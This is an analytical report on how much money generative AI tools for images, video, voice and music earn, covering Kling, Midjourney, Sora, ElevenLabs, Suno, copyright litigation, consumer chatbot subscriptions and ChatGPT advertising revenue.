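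These times are illustrative and vary widely with the model and picture quality. How many clips people throw away is a bigger uncertainty. An editor who keeps one clip in five needs 60 of them for a finished minute, which costs $12. The seller earns something on each discarded clip if the customer pays by the clip, but under a flat monthly fee each one reduces the seller's margin.

Midjourney's prices show how this works for subscriptions. Its $10 plan includes 3.3 hours of fast chip time a month and its $30 plan includes 15 hours, according to *Midjourney Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. That is about $3 an hour on the first plan and $2 on the second. At $2.40 an hour, a subscriber who used all 15 hours would cost Midjourney $36 but pay only $30. The $30 plan also includes unlimited images at a slower speed. Midjourney must therefore either run on cheaper chips or count on most subscribers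 not using it every day. It has operated without investors' money, so it presumably does one or both.

Video has been much less profitable. In 2025 Kling had revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan and, according to Kuaishou, an unaudited net loss of 1.9 billion. It spent roughly 2.7 yuan for every yuan it took in. That spending includes developing new models and finding customers, so it doesn't prove that each clip loses money. A person familiar with the business told 每日经济新闻 that Kling expects its first break-even quarter at the end of 2028.

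Kuaishou expects capital expenditure of 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mainly on computing for Kling and its other large models. Assuming a 10% return, a five-year life and a 60% margin, as in the earlier calculations, Kuaishou would need about 11.4 billion yuan of revenue a year to repay the 2026 spending. Kling's revenue is running at 3.4 billion a year, about 30% of that. Some of the chips serve Kuaishou's advertising and other products, so Kling doesn't have to cover the whole sum, but the shortfall is still an example of the general problem with AI investment.

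Kuaishou made most of this year's computing purchases in the first half and plans to rent more of the computing for Kling from now on, which should ease pressure on its cash flow.

Adobe's operating margin slipped from 36.3% to 34.8% over the year, which is consistent with rising computing costs but could have other causes. The margin is still high enough for Adobe to give image generation away for longer than a start-up can afford to.

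### What happened to Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, on September 30, 2025, along with an app for making and sharing short clips. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, treats the launch as the point when the industry had to take AI seriously. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the app because it was short of computing power and wanted to concentrate on coding and business products.

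Developing the model was probably not the main expense. DoNews cites an estimate by the research firm Factorial Funds that training the original Sora took between 4,200 and 10,500 H100 chips for a month. Renting that many chips at $2.40 an hour each would cost between $7 million and $18 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. DoNews puts the cost at $126 million a month, but that is the price of buying 4,200 chips, which last for years.

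Serving the public is harder to justify. At the 20 cents a clip assumed above, someone who makes ten clips a day costs the provider $60 a month. Few people would pay that much to amuse their friends, and advertising would have to bring in a lot per user to cover it. The provider could instead use the same chips to serve programmers whose employers pay by the token.

Sora is therefore good evidence that free video entertainment for the public doesn't work as a business at 2026 costs. It is weaker evidence about paid video for work, because Higgsfield reached its $1 billion in the same period with customers who had something to sell. Sora also suggests that, while chips are scarce, creative uses have to earn as much per chip as coding does or they will lose priority.

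### Trying a tool and paying for one

Surveys usually find that most creative workers use AI. Adobe's survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, cited by Woodbridge and O'Hare, put the share at 86%, but Adobe sells these tools, and trying one once is enough to count as use. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* reports a lower figure from Gallup's panel of American workers, with about one in four artists using AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. The artists use it mostly to find ideas and do small tasks.

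Neither figure measures how many people pay. Menlo Ventures has estimated that only about 3% of people who use consumer AI pay for it. Subscriptions bring in about 40% of Kling's revenue, or $200 million a year at the current pace. If subscribers pay an average of $10 a month, Kling would have about 1.7 million of them, less than 2% of the more than 100 million people who have used it. The same calculation gives Midjourney between 1.4 million subscribers, if all of them are on the $30 plan, and 4.2 million, if all are on the $10 plan.

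That is a respectable number of customers for a design product. High usage can still bring in little revenue, because people who use AI for ideas need only a few images a week, and a free allowance will often cover them.

Makridis also finds little sign that AI has lowered artists' earnings. In American data up to 2024, pay in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI moved much like pay in the others. Employers had not begun to save on creative wages, which weakens the case that AI companies will collect what employers now spend on them. The data end before the current video models, so this may have changed.

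Film studios have gone further in adopting AI video tools than they had before. According to ITBear's transcript, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), Kuaishou used its November earnings call to name *Mini Boss*, an international animated feature that used Kling in producing 4K footage for cinemas. It also described studios using Kling for pre-visualisation, or making a rough version of a scene before filming it. These are real professional uses, but Kuaishou sells Kling, chose the examples itself and did not mention what the studios paid.

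Some buyers are unimpressed. Woodbridge and O'Hare quote Charles Cecil, who runs the studio behind the *Broken Sword* games, calling AI "an expensive mistake". Others worry about how actors and audiences will react. When a company presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, in Zurich in September 2025, the American actors' union replied that she was not an actor. Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that audiences will tolerate AI-made work only above a certain standard of quality. If they are right, a studio can't save money just by accepting the model's first output, and the discarded clips and human editing raise the cost again.

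### Copyright

Most image and video models were trained on other people's work, and the companies that sell them may yet have to pay for it. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a thousand works could cost Midjourney $150 million, nearly a third of its yearly revenue. A settlement that included a licence would probably cost less at first, but the company would have to keep paying every year.

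Magnific's chief executive, Joaquín Cuenca, puts the responsibility on the customer: "If you ask for Mickey Mouse and you get Mickey Mouse, that's on you". That will not reassure advertising agencies, which are the sort of customer these companies want. An agency that can't be sure who owns a picture may hire a photographer instead.

An investor quoted by 每日经济新闻 thinks intellectual-property disputes abroad have held Seedance back and given Kling an opening there. The investor also warns that Kling has less money to survive a dispute of its own.

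Governments could make licences compulsory. In a British consultation, 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations who answered through the main online form wanted AI companies to license copyrighted work in every case, and 3% supported the government's preferred system, under which owners would have to opt out. People who answer a copyright consultation mostly have copyrights to protect, so these figures show the strength of the opposition rather than public opinion. If a compulsory licence took 10% of revenue, an arbitrary rate, the sellers in the table would pay rights holders about $300 million a year. Midjourney might be able to afford its share, but Kling already loses money and would lose more.

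### Can these tools become a large business?

The best reason to expect growth is that companies need far more pictures than they can now afford. A shop with 1,000 products might pay a photographer $40 for each, or $40,000 in total. If AI does the job for 50 cents a product, the shop spends $500. It would need 80 times as many pictures to spend as much as before. It might use that many by showing each coat on people of different ages, in different weather, and in an advertisement for each city. Localisation is similar. A company that could never afford to film its training course in 20 languages may be willing to pay to have one presenter appear to speak all of them.

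There are signs that demand for AI video is growing. HeyGen's recurring revenue doubled in eight months. On Kuaishou, the number of short dramas active each day has risen by more than 350% since January, which 每日经济新闻 attributes partly to AI making them cheaper to produce. A technology investor, quoted in the newspaper under a pseudonym, ranked video models among the AI products outside coding that best fit their market. ByteDance, which can see the demand for its own video model, Seedance, plans capital expenditure of about 200 billion yuan a year, though that covers much besides video.

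The argument for a low ceiling is that, even if all of that is true, much of the money may not go to the companies that make the tools. General chatbots already make images at no extra charge, and most people who want a birthday card or a picture for a slide don't need anything better. CapCut offers AI editing to hundreds of millions of people. Professionals want more control, but the companies that provide it compete for the same customers, and their models overtake one another every few months. The brokerage arm of the Chinese aviation group AVIC expects price competition among models to make API access cheaper and video producers to benefit most. If producers make more short dramas but pay less for each, the model companies can end up with no more revenue than before, which is roughly what happened to Kling between March and September.

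Prices for AI coding tools are falling too, yet revenue from them has soared. This may be because a single customer can find more use for them. A programmer can leave an agent running all night on tests and repairs that nobody needs to look at until morning. But somebody has to watch every video, first to choose it and then, if it is an advertisement, to be persuaded by it. Software increasingly chooses among advertisements, but the hours people spend looking at screens can't grow tenfold.

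These tools would need to earn about ten times as much to matter much to the whole investment. That would be roughly $32 billion a year, a tenth of what the 2026 data centres require. Tenfold growth would take a little over two years at HeyGen's recent pace and about two and a half at the pace of Adobe's AI-first products. But both companies started from a small base, and Kling grew faster than either until March, then stalled. Its revenue for October to December, the first full quarter since Kling 4.0 began rolling out, should show whether a better model is enough to restart growth.

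## What music and voice tools earn

Music and voice tools bring in roughly $900 million a year, less than 3% of what businesses spend on coding tools. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, earns about two-thirds of that, and Suno, which turns written descriptions into songs, earns the rest. The total leaves out smaller sellers, which probably wouldn't raise it much. Creative tools as a whole, including those for images, video and design, earn between $3.4 billion and $5.9 billion a year.

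Voice and music tools have little in common as businesses. Most buyers of voice tools are companies, such as publishers producing audiobooks, studios dubbing films into German, and banks that need their phones answered. They pay more as they use more, and they compare the price with the wages of a narrator or a call-centre worker. Music tools are bought mostly by individuals, who pay a fixed monthly price for a hobby. Suno has chosen this market deliberately. TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman* (2026) reports that Shulman calls Suno a consumer entertainment company and is turning down deals with advertising agencies. Combining voice and music into a single total for "AI audio" would make music look like a much bigger business than it is.

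### Voice: ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $350 million at the end of 2025 and more than $500 million four months later. In January its chief executive had put the year-end figure at "over $330M", according to *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026). The two year-end figures can both be true, but they show how imprecise such announcements are.

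Sacra, a firm that estimates the revenue of private companies, puts ElevenLabs at $600 million in June. ElevenLabs grew about 9% a month in the first four months of the year, and two more months at that pace would bring it to almost exactly $600 million, so the estimate may be more an extrapolation than new evidence. At that pace, ElevenLabs would end 2026 at about $1 billion.

The company attributes its growth to businesses that use voice agents for customer support, sales, hiring and marketing. A voice agent typically turns the caller's speech into text, has a language model write a reply, and speaks it. Sacra gives the example of Revolut, a financial app, which introduced ElevenLabs' agents for more than 4 million customers in January and now resolves their problems eight times faster.

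Narration and dubbing are creative uses, but an agent that answers a bank's phone is a customer service product, so by the definitions used here it belongs with other professional tools. ElevenLabs started by selling speech to creators and publishers and later added agents for large companies, according to Stripe, which handles its payments. If agents now bring in half of ElevenLabs' $600 million, creative music and voice tools together earn only about $600 million a year, and the $300 million from agents may already be included in Menlo's $2.7 billion for customer success.

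Half could be too high an estimate of the agents' share of revenue. Gülen reports that Fortune 500 companies use the agents for more than 50,000 calls a month. At a dollar a call, 50,000 calls a month would bring in $600,000 a year, about a fifth of 1% of the company's revenue at the time. Either the number describes a single customer, or ordinary speech generation still brought in nearly all the revenue in January.

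Investors have put more than $550 million into ElevenLabs' latest funding round, which began in February at a valuation of $11 billion, Music Business Worldwide reports. Sacra now lists a valuation of $22 billion. Deutsche Telekom is both an investor in ElevenLabs and a customer, so a little of its revenue comes from a company that gains when ElevenLabs looks successful.

### Music: Suno and Udio

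Suno's latest figures are from February 2026, when it had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million of annual recurring revenue. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) repeated them in September. They are now more than nine months old, so the current totals could be much higher.

Menlo Ventures, which also estimates business spending on AI, led Suno's funding round in November 2025. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Amy Wu Martin, who led the investment, said in July that Suno had grown fourfold since the round. Suno's run rate was about $200 million when Menlo invested, so fourfold growth in revenue would mean $800 million. Suno would have had good reason to announce that figure, and the article still gives $300 million, so Wu Martin may have meant growth in something else, such as use.

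The February figures can be checked against Suno's prices, which Music Business Worldwide's *Suno* gives as $10 a month for the Pro plan and $30 for Premier. Revenue of $300 million from 2 million subscribers is $150 each a year, or $12.50 a month. If everyone pays month by month, this mix produces it:

| Plan | Subscribers | Monthly price | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1,750,000 | $10 | $210 million |
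| Premier | 250,000 | $30 | $90 million |
| Total | 2,000,000 | | $300 million |

The plans cost $8 and $24 a month for subscribers who pay a year in advance. If all subscribers paid that way, about 560,000 would have to be on Premier to reach the same total.

Recorded music earned $29.6 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the record industry's trade body, IFPI. Suno's revenue is about 1% of that, and at $150 a subscriber, Suno would need almost 200 million subscribers to match it. This comparison slightly overstates Suno's relative size, because IFPI counts what record companies receive after streaming services take their share, while Suno's figure is the full price customers pay. The whole record industry earns less than a tenth of the $321 billion a year needed to repay the 2026 data centres.

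Suno's growth up to February came from customers who paid less. An investor presentation that Billboard obtained in November 2025, described by Radio X, listed 1 million subscribers. Subscribers therefore doubled in about three months while revenue rose by half, so the average subscriber's payment fell from roughly $200 a year to $150.

Many of Suno's subscribers may not stay long, since the presentation put the share who remain after 30 days at about 25%. If that means paying subscribers, then of every 100 people who join at $10 a month, only 25 pay a second time, and the group's monthly payments fall from $1,000 to $250. Multiplying one month's sales by twelve would then be misleading, because Suno would have to replace most of those customers. But the presentation also gives a weekly figure of 78%, and after a week monthly subscribers have already paid for the full month. Both figures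 may therefore measure how many subscribers still use Suno, not how many still pay.

Low retention would fit how people use Suno. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, describes birthday songs and tributes to people in hospices, and doubts that such uses can sustain a business worth billions. Someone who wants a song for a wedding needs only a one-month subscription. Wu Martin, who makes songs for her son, thinks the habit is more durable. She calls it "single-player creation", which means making something for one's own pleasure and not for an audience.

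Investors have so far agreed with her. They put $250 million into Suno in November 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion, and more than $400 million in June 2026 at $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). The second valuation is 18 times Suno's February run rate.

Udio, Suno's main rival, has disclosed much less about its sales, which are probably small. In October 2025, after settling with Universal Music, it stopped letting users download their songs, which makes the songs less valuable to anyone who wants to publish them.

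### Selling the songs

None of this money comes from streams of AI songs. When someone makes a song with Suno and releases it on Spotify or Deezer, the royalties go to that person. A company can earn a lot from selling the tool even if the songs earn almost nothing, which is roughly what has happened.

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed data. It was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in 2025 (Deezer, 2025) and almost 75,000 in April 2026, according to *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the figure at nearly 90,000 in October 2026, with these tracks making up more than half of uploads on peak days. Yet they accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

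Fraud explains much of the gap between uploads and listening. Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, so a fraudster can upload songs, have software play them and collect a share. Spreading 500,000 plays across a thousand songs attracts less suspicion than giving them all to one song with no fans, and AI makes it cheap to produce that many songs. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how much music people want to hear.

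If 85% of the streams of AI songs are fake, real listening to those songs makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. If AI songs earned that share of the record industry's total revenue of $29.6 billion, they would make between $44 million and $133 million a year, less than half of what Suno earns from subscriptions. The estimate is rough, partly because it combines a fraud rate for 2025 with a listening share for 2026.

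Deezer's data suggest that listeners aren't looking for AI music, but don't prove that they dislike it. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low listening to this. A service that recommended these tracks would presumably see more people listen to them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if they treat AI music as a serious problem.

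Listeners who reject AI songs seem to object to where the music comes from rather than how it sounds, and a better model won't change that. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Tossing a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, so the listeners did worse than chance, perhaps because they assumed that a song was human unless it sounded odd. Even so, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music.

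Deezer's data are a very poor measure of demand for the tools. Suno's users generate 7 million tracks a day, according to a figure Lazarus cites. Even if every AI track that reaches Deezer came from Suno, they would be only 1.3% of that output. Suno makes two versions of each song, so the share of finished songs might be twice as high, but nearly all of them would still stay on Suno or on users' phones. Deezer's data therefore miss people who pay for Suno to make songs for private use.

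Some Suno subscribers do pay in order to upload. Deezer's 90,000 tracks a day are about 2.7 million a month. If each uploader releases 100 a month, there are 27,000 uploaders, barely 1% of Suno's subscribers. If each releases ten, there are 270,000, enough that losing them would significantly reduce Suno's revenue.

Fully AI-generated songs will soon earn even less, because YouTube announced on December 4, 2026, that it was excluding them from the money it pays out of YouTube Music and Premium subscriptions. *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge* (Boles, 2026) reports that Shulman endorsed the decision three days later. Suno doesn't receive those royalties, so the decision doesn't directly reduce its revenue. But it offers commercial rights as a benefit of its paid plans, and the decision makes those rights less valuable.

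### Do working musicians pay?

Shulman says professional artists use Suno widely but quietly. They have a reason to keep quiet, since more than 1,800 independent artists support class actions against Suno and Udio. This makes his claim hard to check, and he has a commercial interest in making it because his company sells Suno subscriptions.

The survey evidence doesn't show how much professionals spend, because Gallup's figure for artists who use AI frequently covers every kind of artist and doesn't show who pays. Suno's prices give a better idea of the most that professionals could be spending. Its production software, Suno Studio, comes with the Premier plan. For the February figures to be consistent, between 250,000 and 560,000 people would have to hold that plan. If all of them were working musicians, they would pay between $90 million and about $160 million a year, but many are surely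 keen amateurs.

The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. This professional use is probably valuable, but it takes one subscription at $10 or $30 a month. Unlike a programmer who pays by the token, a songwriter who makes twice as many demos may pay Suno no more than before.

### Who has settled and who is still suing

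In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both Suno and Udio for training their models on copyrighted recordings without permission. Two and a half years later they have gone different ways:

| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 | Settled in 2025 |
| Universal | Two suits in court | Settled in October 2025 |
| Sony | Two suits in court | Still in court |

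Udio accepted the stricter terms. Its users can make songs but can't download them, and Universal and Warner have licensed their music for a new platform on that basis. Suno's deal with Warner lets paying subscribers keep downloading songs, up to a monthly limit, and required Suno to build licensed models. As part of the deal, Suno also bought Songkick, Warner's concert-discovery app. Suno has since signed licences with BMG and Believe. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the agreements share revenue with rights holders but would not say how much.

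Suno released its licensed models, called v6, on September 9, 2026, and retired the old ones the same day. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026), Suno trained v6 from scratch without any recordings from Universal or Sony. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports that both companies argue Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Brody has confirmed that v6 drew on lessons from the earlier models, including which of two songs users preferred, and the labels may be referring to something like this. If a court agreed with them, Suno could be infringing copyright even though it pays for licences.

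The older models are the more immediate danger. Suno admitted in September that it had used a program to download training audio from YouTube. Its main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without a licence. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the original case covers about 560 recordings and that Universal and Sony filed another on September 18 over 60,202 more.

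That second suit raises the damages Suno could owe. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a work, 560 recordings would cost it $84 million, which it could pay out of the money it raised in June. For 60,202 recordings the maximum is $9 billion, well above the company's value. Courts rarely award the maximum on that scale, and American law allows as little as $750 a work, which would make the total $45 million. Suno asked the court on October 30 to pause the second suit until the judge has decided on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Winning on fair use would remove much of the risk, but losing would probably force Suno to settle on whatever terms Universal and Sony wanted.

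Songwriters and publishers have their own claims. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a case against Suno in Munich on July 31, and its counterparts in Denmark and Canada are suing too. The publisher Round Hill wants damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and it says it won't settle. Sony has filed a second suit in New York against an AI music company, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. That company is almost certainly Udio, because the Suno cases are in Boston.

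Musicians may see little of the settlement money. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American musicians' union has sued Warner and Universal over it.

### Royalties, downloads and margins

At 7 million tracks a day, Suno's $300 million of yearly revenue is about 12 cents a track, which must cover computing, staff and lawyers. The cost of its licences depends on how it pays for them. If it owes rights holders a share of revenue, the cost rises and falls with sales. Suno would pay $60 million a year at 20%, and $180 million at 60%, which is closer to what music streaming services pay. It would be hard to make a profit on the remaining $120 million.

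With a royalty on each track, Suno would also owe money on songs made by people who have never paid for it, who are most of the people who have tried it. Two cents a track would come to about $51 million a year, or 17% of revenue. If free users made enough songs to double the total without buying anything, the royalty would double but revenue would not rise. Udio has reportedly agreed to pay a royalty on each track. When Lazarus asked Wu Martin what would happen if a court imposed one on Suno, she declined to discuss it.

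Since September 3, Suno has limited downloads to 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers, 60 a month for Premier subscribers, and seven in total for free users, according to its *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). The limits affect Suno's revenue more than its costs, because Suno spends its money on computing when it generates a song, and sending out the finished file costs almost nothing. Suno now sells extra downloads, which brings in more from heavy users, but it may lose subscribers who paid mainly for the files.

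People who upload songs in bulk may be able to avoid Suno's new limits by moving from the $10 plan to the $30 Premier plan. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* notes that Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio. Someone who released 500 songs a month, about the most that one $10 plan can generate, needed only one such plan before September and would now need 25, at $250. If bulk uploaders switch to Premier instead, the new rule would raise Suno's revenue without doing much for Deezer.

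Suno could try to cover its royalties by raising prices, but it may not be able to raise them much. In May, Spotify announced a deal with Universal that will let its subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of the label's artists. Remixing is already common on Suno, where nearly a quarter of the songs are derived from other songs. Spotify has the licence from Universal that Suno lacks, and its customers already pay for music every month.

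## What consumers pay for, and what advertising adds

Individuals pay far more for general chatbots than for AI music, video or pictures. Their subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude probably bring in between $23 billion and $27 billion a year, of which perhaps $16 billion to $23 billion is for uses other than coding. Advertising inside ChatGPT adds $2 billion or $3 billion. Meta and Google also use generative AI to sell more advertising. The extra revenue may exceed what ChatGPT earns from advertisements, but neither company reports it separately.

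### A small group of heavy spenders

The most detailed figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) uses YipitData's records of what a panel of Americans spend on their personal bank and credit cards. In August 2026, 4.5% of American consumers paid for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. *a16z深度报告* (赵) reports that this share comes from a second panel, of emailed receipts, and was 2.1% a year earlier. Nearly half of Americans say they use AI, and a quarter use it every day.

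Those who do pay spend very different amounts:

| Group of payers | Share of observed spending | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19.5% | $903 |
| Top 10% | about 50% | about $230 |
| Bottom 50% | 16.6% | about $15 |
| All payers | 100% | about $46 |

Only the $903 average is published, and the others are calculated from it and the shares of spending. The median payer spends about $25 a month. 凤凰网's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026) reports that this amount has hardly grown, while the top 1% have raised their spending by 80% in 18 months.

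The heavy spenders mostly buy tools for making things. 赵 lists n8n, which links programs into automated workflows, fal, which gives developers access to image and video models, and the agents Manus and Hermes. These spenders also buy creative tools such as Higgsfield, HeyGen and the design program Figma. Further down the ranking by total spending, Superhuman, the writing assistant formerly called Grammarly, comes fourth, so a writing product can succeed even though every chatbot also offers writing. Suno comes seventh and ElevenLabs tenth.

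Few people spend $903 a month on a hobby, and PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) compares these budgets to those for business software. Many of the top 1% are probably freelancers or small-company founders who use a personal card, so some "consumer" revenue is spending on work, including coding.

The consumer card panels also cover only the United States and leave out what employers pay by invoice or company card. When someone subscribes through an iPhone, the card statement may show only Apple's name. Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in the results, since it has invested in OpenAI, Cursor and ElevenLabs. One of its main findings is that 29 of the 50 AI sellers with the highest consumer spending don't appear in its rankings by traffic, so a start-up can do well without a mass audience. That conclusion suits a firm that funds start-ups. The 4.5% figure is easier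 to believe because it is less favorable to the firm's interests.

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found an even smaller share of people paying. It examined card transactions by 174 million Americans, 2.9% of whom were paying for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok in April 2026. Part of the difference is timing. If the share in the receipt panel rose steadily over the year, it would have been about 3.7% in April. Purchases through app stores may explain some of the rest.

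Few people pay, probably because the free versions are good enough for most. Price is probably not the main reason, since Americans who earn more than $200,000 a year are only 1.7 times as likely to subscribe as those who earn less than $50,000. If price were the main obstacle, the gap would likely be wider.

Egan and colleagues also found that subscribers leave easily. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers are still paying after a year, so a company with 100 subscribers must find 55 to 80 new ones in that time to stay the same size. Customers tend to switch when a rival releases a major new model. This seems to have happened to Claude in the summer of 2026, when its new subscriptions slowed and cancellations rose while ChatGPT's growth picked up after a July release. Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will hold prices down and leave much of the benefit with consumers. That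 would hurt investors who are counting on higher prices to repay the cost of data centres.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn from individuals

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reports that the company's run rate had passed $40 billion by mid-August, about double the figure at the end of 2025. By the end of September it was about $50 billion.

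OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report for this, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the stall to OpenAI's latest model. The stall has lasted only two months, and OpenAI's sales had slowed before and then recovered. Its run rate is also less certain than most, because it adds a forecast of customers' usage to the revenue from current subscriptions.

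OpenAI doesn't publish its consumer revenue, so it has to be estimated from subscriber numbers. In early December, the company announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that this total includes business plans, while the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February did not. ChatGPT also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. With business users included in both totals, the number of subscribers rose by roughly 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million, rather than doubling as the headline figures suggest.

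Egan and colleagues cite an estimate that consumer subscriptions supplied 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026. At a $20 billion run rate, that is $12 billion a year, equivalent to 50 million people paying $20 a month. ChatGPT Plus usually costs $20 a month, so the estimate is at least plausible.

Suppose that business users have since doubled to about 20 million, which leaves 80 million individual subscribers. If the 30 million new individual subscribers also pay $20 a month, consumer revenue is now about $19 billion a year. If they pay $8 for cheaper plans, it is about $15 billion. The lower figure may be more accurate. Only about 12 million Americans (4.5% of adults) pay for any of the three main chatbots, so most of ChatGPT's subscribers must live elsewhere, often in countries where OpenAI charges less.

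Anthropic depends much less on consumers. Egan and colleagues estimate that they account for about 20% of its sales, which would be almost $14 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. The 20% figure is probably too high now, because businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and some of the rest came from business subscriptions.

Counting subscribers gives a lower figure. In the United States, Claude has a third as many subscribers as ChatGPT. The same ratio worldwide would give it about 27 million, though it probably has fewer because it is less popular abroad. But more of them choose expensive plans. According to 赵, 7.3% of Claude's paying consumers are on the Max plan, which starts at $100 a month, while 1.1% of ChatGPT's are on its equivalent. If the rest of Claude's subscribers pay $20, the average is about $26 a month, and Claude earns roughly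 $8 billion a year from individuals.

Google's income from Gemini subscriptions is harder to estimate because the company moved existing paying customers onto its AI plan, which raised the number of AI subscribers without necessarily bringing in new money.

### What the subscriptions are for

The largest study of what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. They used software to classify a sample of messages from free and paying individuals, without anyone reading them. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. The table applies the shares for mid-2025 to the $15 billion to $19 billion that individuals now pay:

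| Use | Share of messages | Same share of subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | $4.4–5.5 billion |
| Looking for information | 24% | $3.6–4.6 billion |
| Writing and editing | 24% | $3.6–4.6 billion |
| Images and other media | 7% | $1.1–1.3 billion |
| Programming | 4% | $0.6–0.8 billion |
| Everything else | 12% | $1.8–2.3 billion |

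On these figures, ChatGPT would earn more than twice as much from pictures as Midjourney does. But the last column is only a starting point, because a category's share of use can differ from its share of revenue. At most one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so many of the messages come from people who bring in no subscription revenue. Subscribers don't pay by the message either. A subscriber may ask 200 questions about cooking and two about a tax return, and keep the subscription only for help with the tax return.

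Programming is the use that the table is most likely to understate. If paying users sent a quarter of all messages, including every programming message, programming would make up about 17% of their messages, four times its share of the total. Since the study, OpenAI has also put much more effort into its coding agent, Codex, which ChatGPT subscriptions include.

Coding was already much more common among Claude's users. Anthropic's *Economic Index* put it at 36% of conversations in the consumer app in August 2025. Coding's share of revenue may be higher still because the Max plan costs more. With 7.3% of subscribers paying $100 for Max and the others paying $20, Max supplies 28% of subscription revenue. If everyone on Max is a programmer, and coding accounts for 36% of the remaining revenue, then coding supplies 54% of what individuals pay for Claude.

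Coding would therefore account for between 4% and 17% of ChatGPT's consumer subscriptions and between 36% and 54% of Claude's. That leaves $16 billion to $23 billion a year from all other uses, or 5% to 7% of the $321 billion needed to repay the 2026 data centres. The range depends on several guesses, the largest of which is the number of ChatGPT's individual subscribers. Still, this non-coding revenue is several times what all the specialised creative tools earn, and most of it comes from advice, information and writing.

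### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users will probably never subscribe, so OpenAI has begun to show them advertisements. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after its launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on November 30.

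The $2 billion is the safer figure, because the $3 billion reflects one of the busiest shopping periods of the year. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's run rate. It comes to $2.50 a year for each weekly user, compared with $240 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month. If OpenAI's total run rate includes advertising, the rest of its business must have shrunk slightly in October and November, because advertising grew and the total did not.

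Advertisers may still be experimenting. OpenAI had "tens of thousands" of them in August, so the average advertiser was spending at an annual rate of about $11,000 to $50,000, which a large company can treat as a trial. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before the announcement, several advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing. The later growth suggests that some advertisers disagreed, or at least that new ones were willing to try the ads.

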